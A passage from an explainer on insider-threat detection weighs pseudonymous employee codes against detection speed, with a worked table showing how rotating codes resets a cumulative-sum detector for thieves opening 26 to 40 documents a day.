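The last option is for the company to store each person's activity under a random code and have a different team keep the list that links codes to names. Detectors can still build a baseline for each code, and analysts ask for the name only when they have good reason. This takes some time and makes it harder to check for innocent explanations, such as a travel booking, but it preserves most of the evidence.

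Detection becomes much harder if the company changes the codes often to prevent people from recognising a colleague's habits, because each new code resets the cumulative sum described earlier. The table uses the same example, with a normal average of 20 documents a day, an allowance of 5 and an alarm above 40. It assumes that the intruder starts on the day the code changes and that the detector is already set to the normal average.

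| Documents opened each day | Permanent code | New code every 20 working days | New code every 5 working days | New code daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Day 3 | Day 3 | Day 3 | Never |
| 30 | Day 9 | Day 9 | Never | Never |
| 26 | Day 41 | Never | Never | Never |

Changing codes every 20 working days would therefore protect employees somewhat and still let the company catch the two faster thieves. A company worried about slower thieves could have the detector link old codes to new ones automatically, without showing analysts the link. The linking table would then need as much protection as the list of names.
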